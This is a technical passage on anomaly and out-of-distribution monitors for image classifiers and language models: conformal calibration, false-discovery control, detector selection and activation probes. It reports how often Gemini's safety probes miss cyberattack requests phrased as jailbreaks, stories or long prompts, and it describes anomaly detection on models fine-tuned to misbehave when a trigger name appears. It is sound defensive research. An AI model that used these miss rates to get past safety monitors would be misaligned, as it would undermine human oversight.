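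Shared errors are also more likely because all monitors of a classifier read the same network. If its last layers represent an elephant much like a stop sign, every monitor that reads those layers may accept the elephant. In Shah's apple-leaf experiment, both the softmax score and energy tended to rank flowers as more normal than leaves, so their agreement would have made the wrong ranking look correct.

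Prediction error has no useful counterpart here, because the obvious candidate, the classifier's accuracy, is the same for every monitor attached to that classifier. Artificial anomalies can still be used, and developers of classifiers can also use held-out classes. Artificial anomalies also gave the best results on time series, so a program that can create plausible stand-ins for real anomalies should rank monitors on those before it relies on agreement between monitors.

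The objection about computation is weaker for monitors, because many of them can share one set of stored activations, so running the whole pool may take little longer than running one. That makes consensus a practical check for coding errors, such as the score that seems reversed in Monitizer's published results.

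## Setting the alarm threshold and combining monitors

Once a program has picked a monitor, it has to decide at which score the alarm goes off. To do this, it sorts the scores of n calibration inputs, the in-distribution (ID) inputs set aside for computing p-values. For a target false alarm rate α, it computes

j = α(n + 1), rounded down

The monitor then raises an alarm whenever a new input scores higher than the j-th highest calibration score. With 999 calibration signs and α = 5%, j is 50. At most 49 calibration signs can score as high as or higher than an input that raises an alarm, so its p-value is at most (1 + 49)/1,000 = 0.05.

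Training images are unsuitable for calibration. A nearest-neighbour monitor gives every stored training image a distance of zero to itself, so a program that calibrated on those images would set the threshold at zero and flag almost every new input. Unnoticed anomalies in the calibration set raise the threshold too far. Suppose 1,000 images from the road include 10 billboards, and the billboards have the highest scores. With a 5% target, only 40 of the 990 ordinary images score above the threshold, so the real false alarm rate is about 4%. With a 1% target, the threshold equals a billboard's score, and the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm.

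### What calibration guarantees

Statisticians call this method conformal calibration. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give its guarantee for a new ID input:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1

The guarantee holds for any score and any number of calibration inputs, under two conditions. First, the score must not be trained on the calibration data, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes. Second, the calibration inputs and the new input must be exchangeable, which means every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

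Data from the road can easily violate the assumption behind the guarantee. If the developer calibrates on summer images, the guarantee doesn't cover winter. A thousand consecutive frames from one drive are also a poor calibration set for the next drive, because they show the same few streets in the same light.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only ID inputs, so a monitor that detects almost no billboards can still meet its target.

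The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, while a developer usually has only one. For a score without ties, Bates and colleagues describe how the real false alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another:

false alarm rate ~ Beta(j, n + 1 − j)

With 100 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the real rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 inputs, it exceeds 12% for fewer than one in a hundred. Lower targets need more calibration inputs, because the relative spread of the real rate is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of inputs and α is the target rate. To keep the real rate within about 20% of the target in most cases, nα should be about 100. That requires 2,000 inputs for a target of 5% and 10,000 for a target of 1%.

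A developer who wants more certainty can use stricter p-values. Bates and colleagues raise each p-value by an amount that depends on n and on the risk the developer accepts. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a risk of 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. For at least 90% of calibration sets, the real false alarm rate stays within the target at every threshold at once, so the developer can compare results at many thresholds before choosing one.

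### False alarms when anomalies are rare

A false alarm rate that sounds low can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of inputs is OOD, D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD, and the monitor detects 90% of them.

| False alarm rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
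|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 29,970 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The first row corresponds to Monitizer's default floor, which lets a monitor reject up to 30% of ID images. The table is optimistic because it keeps the detection rate at 90%, although raising the threshold usually lowers it. The setting in the last row also requires more than 1,100 calibration inputs before the alarm can go off at all, and over 100,000 for the precision described above.

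Having 4,995 false alarms a day may be tolerable if the car only stores the image for later review, but not if it brakes or hands control to the driver each time.

### Limiting the share of false alarms directly

A user who cares about wasted reviews can set a target for the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which

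p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ r·α/m

and flags the r inputs with the lowest p-values. Suppose a batch of ten inputs has p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045, with the other six above 0.2. With α = 10%, the limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value meets its limit and no later one does, so the procedure flags three inputs.

The p-values in a batch are dependent because they share the same calibration inputs, and some statistical methods fail under such dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure still keeps the FDR at or below α, averaged over calibration sets. They also tested a variant, which also estimates the share of normal inputs, on seven tabular datasets with isolation forest. Outliers made up a tenth of each test set, and the FDR target was 20%. The table shows results for five of the seven datasets in per cent.

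| Dataset | Alarms that were false | Outliers detected | Outliers detected with the stricter p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mammography | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.9 |
| Digits | 20.2 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| Credit card | 19.1 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| Shuttle | 19.6 | 98.1 | 98.0 |

The procedure held the FDR near or below the target on every dataset, but the detection rate ranged from zero to 98%. Calibration can't make up for a detector that doesn't suit the data. The share of detections lost to the stricter p-values also varied, from almost none on Shuttle to three quarters on Digits.

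When anomalies are rarer, the procedure needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001. In the fleet example with α = 10%, about 1,000 of the day's 100,000 inputs would have to reach this value before the procedure could flag any of them. Only about 100 ordinary inputs and at most 100 anomalies will reach it. Including inputs with higher p-values doesn't help, so the procedure normally flags nothing. With 20,000 calibration inputs, 50 inputs at the lowest value are enough. Because the procedure works on whole batches, it suits a nightly review better than a decision in traffic.

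### Choosing and calibrating on the same data

A program that compares many monitors can easily lose the guarantee, for example by picking the monitor with the highest AUROC on a tuning set and then calibrating it on the ID half of the same set. This tends to select monitors that happened to give those particular ID inputs low scores, so the threshold is too low and new ID inputs trigger more alarms than planned.

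Choosing the monitor that raises the most alarms on new data is riskier still. If ten equally good monitors each have a threshold set on 100 calibration signs to target a 10% false alarm rate, their real rates vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the monitor that raises the most alarms on a large batch of ordinary signs has a real false alarm rate of about 15% on average.

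Bai and Jin (2024) explain in *Optimized Conformal Selection* that the choice of monitor treats calibration inputs and new inputs differently, so their scores are no longer exchangeable even if the inputs are. In their experiments, picking the score that led to the most discoveries pushed the false discovery rate far above its target. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, also warn that picking a score this way severely inflates the error rate.

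The simplest fix is to set the threshold on images that were not used to choose the monitor. A developer with 4,000 spare images of signs could use 2,000 to choose the monitor and its settings, and the other 2,000 only to set the threshold. The guarantee then holds, however many candidates the program tried. This is the best solution for most image classifiers, because ordinary images are easy to collect. The guarantee fails only if someone looks at the resulting false alarm rate, goes back to change the monitor and reuses the same 2,000 images.

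Other repairs reuse the data, which is worthwhile when ID data are scarce. For each new input, Bai and Jin pool that input with all the calibration inputs and choose a score by a rule whose result would not change if the new input swapped places with any other member of the pool. This keeps the scores exchangeable. They then adjust the alarm threshold for each input to control the FDR. Choosing between existing scores this way requires no retraining. Also training the scores on all the data can require one fit for each calibration input and each test input, or 2,000 fits for 1,000 of each, although faster variants need only one fit per candidate score. Bai and Jin developed the method for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates, so a developer would have to adapt it to monitors.

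*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) introduces *AdaDetect*, which trains a detector to tell one part of the ID data from a mixture of the remaining ID data and the new inputs. The mixing hides which inputs are new, so the scores in the mixture stay exchangeable. According to *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025), AdaDetect may make fewer detections because it needs an extra data split to choose a model.

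### AutoMS

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *AutoMS*, turn the number of alarms into a legitimate way of choosing a detector, without any labelled anomalies. Their method needs m clean ID inputs and a batch of n new ones, and works as follows:

1. For each candidate, leave out one ID input, fit the candidate on the others and score the one left out. Repeat this for every ID input.
2. Fit the candidate on all ID inputs and score the new batch.
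3. For any threshold t, let G(t) be the share of left-out ID inputs that score at least t. The expected number of false alarms in the batch is then about n·G(t).
4. Lower the threshold as far as possible while n·G(t) stays within a share α of the alarms raised.
5. Choose the candidate that raises the most alarms at its own threshold.

Suppose the batch has 2,000 inputs and α is 10%. At its threshold, candidate A has G = 0.4%, so about 8 of its 80 alarms are false. Candidate B has G = 0.9%, so about 18 of its 180 alarms are false. B therefore finds about 162 anomalies and A about 72. Candidates can be compared by their number of alarms because the estimated share of false alarms, a tenth, is the same for each.

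The experiments used 83 candidates from six algorithms. To save time, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left out a hundredth of the ID data at a time instead of single inputs, which still makes 101 fits per candidate. They compared AutoMS with the best fixed detector, which they could identify only with the test labels, and with MetaOD. A tenth of each test batch consisted of outliers, and the FDR target was 10%. Results are in per cent:

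| Dataset | AutoMS, false share | AutoMS, detected | Best fixed detector, false share | Best fixed detector, detected | MetaOD, false share | MetaOD, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 10.6 | 93.3 | 9.0 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 96.0 |
| Credit card | 9.9 | 75.8 | 8.6 | 67.4 | 50.8 | 85.6 |
| Satellite | 11.4 | 96.8 | 6.9 | 96.3 | 49.5 | 94.8 |
| Shuttle | 10.0 | 94.2 | 8.8 | 91.4 | 57.3 | 68.9 |

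AutoMS detected more outliers than the best fixed detector on all four datasets. Part of the gain comes from a larger share of false alarms, and part from fitting on all the in-distribution data, since the fixed detectors set some aside for calibration. The comparison with MetaOD is weak evidence of which method chooses detectors better, because MetaOD does not limit false alarms.

The guarantee is weaker than that of a fresh split because it holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if leaving out one input barely changes a detector's scores. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* objects that AutoMS reuses the chosen model without adjusting for the choice, and proposes a version that adjusts the score. The inflation was small in the experiments and largest on Satellite, where a variant of AutoMS with a single random split reached 13.4% instead of 10%.

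Rare anomalies are a bigger concern for a road monitor. If 0.1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 2,000 contains about two. The program can always place the threshold just above the highest left-out score, where both G and the estimated share of false alarms are zero. With 2,000 left-out scores, however, about one ordinary input in the batch will exceed that threshold by chance. Even if the monitor catches both anomalies, about a third of its alarms will be false. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues exclude such high thresholds in their theory but consider the limit unnecessary in practice.

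The leave-one-out step in AutoMS also helps less when the candidates are monitors of an existing network. The energy monitor has nothing to fit, so leaving out an input doesn't change its scores, and the method selects and calibrates on the same data. A Mahalanobis monitor needs fitting, but the network stays the same, so each refit takes little compute.

### Integrative conformal p-values

Liang, Sesia and Sun address the case where the user has some labelled anomalies. They found that a detector trained on ID data alone can work much better than a classifier trained to separate the anomalies from the ID data, especially if the data have many dimensions and anomalies are few. Their method uses both kinds of detector and chooses between them automatically.

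The basic version fits one detector to ID data and another to known anomalies, and sets aside part of each group for calibration. Every new input then gets two p-values. The first, u₀, is low if the input looks unusual for a traffic sign. The second, u₁, is low if it looks unusual for a known anomaly. A simple way to combine them is the ratio

r = u₀ / u₁

which is low for inputs that look unlike signs and like known anomalies. Suppose there are 99 calibration signs and the target is 5%:

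| New input | u₀ | u₁ | r | Calibration signs with a ratio this low | Final p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2 of 99 | 0.03 |
| Sign in glare | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 60 of 99 | 0.61 |

Using u₀ alone, the monitor would miss the billboard and flag the sign. Using the known anomalies as well reverses both decisions. The ratio is not a p-value, so the last step is to rank it among the ratios of the calibration signs. For the ranking to be fair, the program must treat all 100 inputs alike, so it has to include the new input in the comparison group when it computes u₀ for the calibration signs.

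The full version takes a collection of detectors and chooses between them by a rule that doesn't depend on which of the 100 inputs is the new one. For example, the program could pool the 100 inputs and pick the detector with the highest AUROC for separating the pool from the known anomalies. A single new input rarely changes the result, but the program must repeat the comparison for each new input.

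Liang, Sesia and Sun report that the method often detects almost as many outliers as the best detector in the collection, and sometimes more. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure isn't guaranteed to control the FDR with these p-values, so they use a more elaborate one for whole batches.

The false alarm guarantee holds whatever the known anomalies are, so a developer could use held-out classes or textures as stand-ins for real ones. If real anomalies look different, the monitor will miss more of them, but it will not raise more false alarms than planned.

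### Putting several monitors on one scale

Instead of choosing one monitor, a program can run several and merge their results. P-values make this possible for scores with different units. Suppose a billboard gets a p-value of 0.04 from energy, 0.002 from the Mahalanobis monitor and 0.30 from the nearest-neighbour monitor. Three ways to merge them are:

- Alarm if any p-value is at most 0.05. Three monitors together can then have a false alarm rate of up to 15%.
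- Multiply the lowest p-value by the number of monitors (the Bonferroni method). This gives 3 · 0.002 = 0.006, which is valid however the monitors depend on each other.
- Add up −2·log p over all monitors (Fisher's method). The sum is 21.3, well above the 5% limit of 12.6 for three p-values.

Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, but monitors of one network use the same activations. In the extreme case, a program combines three copies of the same monitor. If each gives p = 0.10, Fisher's statistic is 13.8 and the alarm goes off, although the evidence is no stronger than one p-value of 0.10. The actual false alarm rate is 12.3% instead of 5%. Bates and colleagues found a similar failure when they used Fisher's method to test whether a batch of inputs contained any outliers, because the inputs shared one calibration set. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a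 nominal 5% error rate rose to 20.5%.

A program can avoid the problem by treating the merged number as the score of a new monitor and calibrating it on fresh ID inputs. The false alarm guarantee then holds for any merging rule and any dependence between the monitors.

### DSDE combines networks

*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) merges p-values from seven networks trained on the same ID data. All seven use the same monitor, the nearest-neighbour distance with k = 50, so the method combines networks rather than different kinds of monitor.

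For each input, DSDE sorts the m p-values and estimates the share π₀ of networks to which the input looks normal. To do so, it looks for the point where the sorted p-values begin to rise steeply. It then computes

qᵢ = π₀ · m · p₍ᵢ₎ / i

and raises an alarm if any qᵢ is at most 0.05. For example, take the p-values 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Without π₀, the first three values of q are all 0.07 and the rest are higher, so there is no alarm. The steep rise comes after the third p-value, which gives π₀ ≈ 0.59. The lowest q drops to 0.04 and the alarm goes off.

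Geng and colleagues report that DSDE lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 11.07% for the best single network to 3.31% on CIFAR-10, and from 48.75% to 41.28% on CIFAR-100. However, DSDE has to run every input through seven networks, including a ResNet-152, and do seven nearest-neighbour searches. The paper gives no running times. Someone who already has one trained network would also have to train or find the other six.

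The choice of monitor still mattered more than the number of networks. The seven networks together had an FPR95 of 34.86% using the softmax score, three times that of the best single network using the nearest-neighbour monitor.

Geng and colleagues also tried simpler rules on the same seven networks:

| Rule | ID images accepted (%) | OOD images accepted (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any network flags the input | 69.87 | 0.19 | 98.78 |
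| Bonferroni | 95.07 | 5.71 | 98.84 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 94.96 | 3.83 | 99.12 |
| DSDE | 94.91 | 3.31 | 99.18 |
| Alarm if half the networks flag the input | 99.98 | 12.11 | 99.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from having seven networks, since the standard Benjamini-Hochberg rule already reaches 3.83%. Voting accepts almost every ID image, so its threshold is too high. This also lets too many OOD images through, which is why Geng and colleagues reject voting. If its AUROC comes from varying one common threshold, voting would miss at most about 1% of OOD images when set to accept 95% of ID images, which would make it better than DSDE.

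These results need an independent check, because some of the networks' errors look implausibly unrelated. Seven independent monitors that each accept 95% of ID images would all accept the same image in 0.95⁷ = 69.8% of cases, almost exactly the 69.87% in the table. But monitors usually reject many of the same images when their networks were trained on the same data. For the Places365 photographs, the same calculation predicts that 0.13% get past all seven monitors, and the published figure is 0.10%. For house numbers it predicts 0.0003%, but the published figure is 0.16%, so the networks clearly make the same mistakes on that dataset. One possible explanation is that the program loaded some datasets in a different random order for each network and merged p-values from different images, which would make the combination look better than it is. This is a guess, as Geng and colleagues do not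 discuss the pattern.

*Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2024) also uses a library of networks. For each input, the algorithm identifies the networks that can recognise it as OOD.

### Why averaging all monitors did badly

In the MetaOOD experiments, averaging the scores of all 11 monitors did significantly worse than using the monitor chosen by meta-learning. Qin and colleagues suspect that monitors that do poorly on many datasets make the average less accurate. DSDE avoids this because it uses one strong monitor throughout.

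Differences in scale between the scores could be another reason. Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while Mahalanobis distances can run into the thousands. The Mahalanobis score, which did badly on ImageNet in the same experiments, would therefore dominate an average of the raw scores. Using p-values removes this problem, but an average still hides a single strong signal. If one monitor gives p = 0.001 and the other ten give 0.5, the average is 0.45. The Bonferroni method gives 0.011 and raises an alarm at the 5% level.

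DSDE also benefits from using separately trained networks, which can learn different features, so one may flag an elephant that another classifies as a stop sign. Combining monitors of a single network lacks this advantage but takes much less computation.

A compromise is to select first and combine afterwards. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) ranks ten candidates (four isolation forests and six support vector machines) by an estimate of how many outliers each would flag, then puts the scores of the top three on a common scale and merges them. In simulations, the method adapted its choice to the test data and kept the FDR within the 10% target. For an image classifier, a similar program could pick the best few monitors on a tuning set, preferably ones that read different layers. It could then merge their p-values and calibrate the result on fresh ID images.

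## Monitors that read the internal states of language models

A monitor for an image classifier can usually read one vector of activations per layer for each image. A language model produces one per layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model with about 8 billion parameters typically has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million activations. Prompts also differ in length, so the monitor has to turn any number of vectors into a single score.

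A language model has no fixed list of classes to hold out, and retraining a large one many times would cost too much. A developer can instead leave a topic out of the monitor's normal data. The omitted topic is a weaker stand-in for an anomaly than a held-out class would be, because the model probably saw the topic in its own training.

### Layers, tokens and pooling

To set up such a monitor, a program has to choose:

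- the layer to read
- the tokens to read, such as only the last one or the whole prompt
- the pooling rule, which combines the tokens into one score
- the type of probe, if the monitor is a probe (a small classifier trained on activations)

The simplest probe is linear. It gives token j the score sⱼ = w · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's activation vector and w is a learned vector. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear probes with several other types. A cosine similarity probe compares the activations with the average activations of each class. Another type uses a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

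Three common pooling rules for n tokens are:

- mean: (1/n) · Σⱼ sⱼ
- maximum: maxⱼ sⱼ
- attention: Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ) for a learned vector q

Suppose a request for malware takes up ten tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. The mean is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, so a threshold of 0 on the mean catches only the short prompt. The maximum is 5 in both prompts, but using the maximum makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each ordinary token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, 59% of ordinary prompts with 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm.

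*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts. An attention probe that was switched to maximum pooling after training missed none but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

### Known harms and unknown anomalies

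A probe learns from labelled examples of a known harm. A program can use the same labels to compare layers, pooling rules and probe types with any search method, from a small grid search to Bayesian optimisation. But the probe may miss a harm that doesn't resemble its examples.

An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations and flags inputs whose activations lie far from them, for instance by Mahalanobis distance. As with image monitors, normal data are enough to set the detector's threshold but not to choose the layer it reads. To choose the layer, a program needs stand-in anomalies, results from other models and tasks, or a label-free measure such as agreement between detectors.

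### EleutherAI's anomaly detectors

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag answers that a model produces by unusual internal processing, even if nobody can tell from the text. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it for the research group EleutherAI in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from an "Alice" group and to follow a faulty rule if the name came from a "Bob" group. The questions covered arithmetic and subjects such as city populations. The detectors learned from easy questions with four names from the Alice group, then had to separate Alice from Bob prompts on harder questions with new names.

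Each detector combined a type of feature with a scoring rule. Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues used attributions, which estimate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if parts of the network had different activations. Probe shifts estimate the same effect on a probe that predicts the model's answer. One of the scoring rules was the local outlier factor, which checks whether an input has fewer close neighbours than those neighbours have themselves. The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks in per cent:

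| Feature and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 63.9 |
| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Probe shifts, Mahalanobis | 84.6 | 65.2 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 93.6 | 79.1 |

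Quantum entropy scored highest on both models, but it also used the unlabelled test prompts to find directions in which they vary more than normal prompts do. Bob prompts were common in the test data. If anomalies were rare, they would add much less variation, and the advantage might disappear.

Among the other detectors, the local outlier factor on activations ranked first on Llama and was within 0.6 points of first on Mistral, so it's a reasonable default. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had also found that attribution methods did not consistently beat methods that read only activations.

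The best choice still varied between tasks. When Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 95.7% on attributions and 51.3% on activations. For questions about which hemisphere a city is in, Mahalanobis distance on probe shifts scored 95.2%, better than attributions or activations.

Results also depended on the model. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 90.9% for Mistral but 49.4% for Llama, which is no better than guessing. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* explains such results by the distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts, which was smaller in Llama. A developer can't measure this distance before seeing some anomalies.

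It's harder to tell how consistent the best layer was. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the published results list layer 25 as the best on several tasks. But on the hemisphere questions, layer 25 scored 79.6%, below the average of 81.2% over the layers tested, so it can't have been the best there. Johnston and colleagues seem to have used one fixed layer per detector for all tasks. On the sentence task, layer 25 scored 72.6%, compared with an average of 54.9% over the layers, so the choice of layer can matter a lot.

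Agreement between detectors would probably not help a program choose one. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC values of the two scoring rules on activations had a correlation of 0.97, so they succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60. A pool that used both activations and attributions would contain more independent detectors, though Johnston and colleagues found that simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve detection.

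### Choosing a layer for a probe

Labels make it much easier to choose a layer. Even so, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that researchers commonly use a fixed middle layer or try only a few layers, and that there is no practical, principled way to identify good ones.

Some recent papers test every layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the data, tests it on the rest and repeats this for each fifth, and then picks the earliest of 32 layers with the highest AUROC. Its probe has a closed-form solution, so testing every layer takes little computation. *TRACE* (2026) selects the layer by accuracy. In a repeat of the test on two models with longer responses and other seeds, every chosen layer was within 0.25 points of the best, so the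 exact layer hardly mattered there. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) searches for the layer by Bayesian optimisation instead of testing every one.

The best layer may depend on the pooling rule, so searching for both together is safer. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) takes this approach for probes that detect vulnerable code, testing four pooling rules and three levels of regularisation at each layer. For all five models, the search selected either the maximum or the maximum over windows of 16 tokens. The probes were 72% to 77% accurate on held-out code, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were close to chance. The search also selected the strongest regularisation every time, which suggests that the grid should have included stronger values.

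As in any search over many candidates, the winning layer tends to look better than it is, although less so because neighbouring layers are similar. *PRISM* (2026) warns that its confidence intervals do not account for this selection. In one of its tests, 3,491 of 10,000 random resamples of the validation data contained only one class. That is about the number expected if only one of ten resampled groups contained the rarer class (0.9¹⁰ = 34.9%), and one such group is far too little data to choose a layer.

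### The grid search in D²-Monitor

*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tunes probes for diffusion language models, which write a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. A linear probe scores the activations at every step. If more than λ of these scores fall within τ of the boundary between safe and unsafe, a larger probe decides.

The program trains on four fifths of the training data and compares settings on the remaining fifth. For the linear probe, it tries six learning rates and five levels of weight decay, or 30 combinations. For one version of the larger probe, it tries 80 combinations of settings, which include four dropout rates. The linear probe determines which examples the larger one learns from, so the program tunes both together. Testing every pair would take 2,400 runs. The program tunes only training settings and keeps the sizes of the probes and the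 layer they read fixed.

The program then sets τ so that about half the examples have at least one step near the boundary. For λ, it picks the value that uses the larger probe least among those whose validation F1 is within a small margin of the best. This is sensible because a tiny lead on validation data may be noise.

On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the tuned monitor reached an F1 of up to 89.5% on the model LLaDA-8B-Instruct, compared with 87.9% for the best single probe. The training data mattered more than the settings. When one version of the monitor was trained on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, it reached 90.1% on that dataset. When it was trained on WildGuardMix instead, it reached only 75.3% on ToxicChat, even though Liu, Chen and colleagues had retuned τ and λ on labelled ToxicChat examples. Llama Guard, a separate language model that classifies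 the text itself, scored 80.4% after the same change of dataset.

### Automated search over probe designs for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design a probe automatically. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best in an automatic test. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs, all reading a layer halfway through the model. Early in the run, it rediscovered a form of maximum pooling. The final design combines the largest and smallest values across all tokens.

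The human researchers' preferred design takes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest. For each design, they trained 100 probes with different random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also set the threshold on validation data. The test results, in per cent, were:

| Error on test data | Attention probe (start) | AlphaEvolve | Human design |
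|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.0 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 9.98 | 9.74 | 8.58 |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 87.88 | 4.76 | 3.03 |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 35.91 | 32.05 | 26.25 |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 2.40 | 11.28 | 2.41 |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 43.39 | 27.61 | 42.46 |
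| Weighted overall error | 3.53 | 2.53 | 2.64 |

AlphaEvolve cut the overall error of the design it started from by 28%, but only tied with the human design. Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating the seed selection many times, and the human design did better 51% of the time. A variant of the human design with maximum pooling had an error of 2.50%, though its results depended more on the seed.

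Most of AlphaEvolve's improvement was on long prompts. None of the three probes was trained on them, but AlphaEvolve's automatic test included some, so the search could select designs that handled them well. The test left out known jailbreaks, and on those the new design missed more than four times as many attacks as the design the search started from, but it improved on attacks rewritten as stories.

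The ranking also depends on the weight given to each type of error. The paper states weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions and 5 for missed attacks, but its published overall errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. Recalculating them with the stated weights gives 7.3% for the starting probe, 4.2% for both AlphaEvolve and the human design, and 3.6% for the variant with maximum pooling. In a separate comparison that gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, AlphaEvolve had an error of 0.96% and the starting probe 0.94%.

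AlphaEvolve's design brought no gain on 12 public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source. With another model, Gemma 2 9B, it had the same median AUROC as an ordinary attention probe, 97.5%, while logistic regression reached 94.4%. On the Gemini task, training the attention probe directly on long prompts lowered its error to 2.38%, slightly lower than with AlphaEvolve's design, but made training 22 times as expensive.

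The search still needed experts. Some of its early progress came from lucky random seeds, so Kramár and colleagues had to train several probes for each design to get a reliable score. They recommend starting with a small run, checking measures that the search doesn't optimise, and fixing the automatic test before a larger run.

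## Testing the selected monitor before and after deployment

A search returns a monitor with an estimate of how well it works, but the program picked that monitor because its estimate was high. A developer therefore needs a test on data that had no influence on the choice. The steps are:

1. Before the search, set aside some ID data and at least one whole kind of OOD data.
2. After the search, fix the monitor, its settings and its threshold, and install it on the hardware and software that will run it. This would catch problems like the Mahalanobis monitor's different results on a CPU and a GPU.
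3. Score some plainly wrong inputs, such as a black image, random noise and a photograph of a face. If most of them score as more normal than ordinary signs, look for a reversed sign in the code.
4. Run the full test once, and report the false alarm rate and the detection rate for each kind of OOD data.
5. Add a confidence interval to every rate.

### Choosing and checking the test data

A monitor needs to be tested on kinds of unfamiliar images that were not used for tuning, as well as on held-out images of the kinds that were. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K and kept only the 32 directions in its features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar objects. The Mahalanobis monitor improved on that set but got much worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs, which a test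 on the first set alone would not have shown.

An average detection rate over all kinds of out-of-distribution input can hide a similar failure. If a monitor detects 99% of 900 textures and 10% of 100 foreign road signs, its overall detection rate is 90.1%, even though it misses 90 of the 100 signs.

If a monitor does badly on one kind of OOD input, the developer can check whether another monitor would help by training a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, as Li and colleagues did. The classifier is trained with labels for both and tested on new examples. Its AUROC is a rough upper limit for monitors that read the same layer without such labels. If that limit is low, further tuning won't help much, and the developer needs another layer or another network. For example, a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats,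 and the Mahalanobis monitor's AUROC on dogs was 53.7%.

An AUROC far below 50% can also come from a faulty test set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the network's training data. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found similar overlaps in other benchmarks, including one that counted "pastry dough" as OOD although ImageNet-1K has a class for dough. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 clean classes by hand, so this step is hard to automate.

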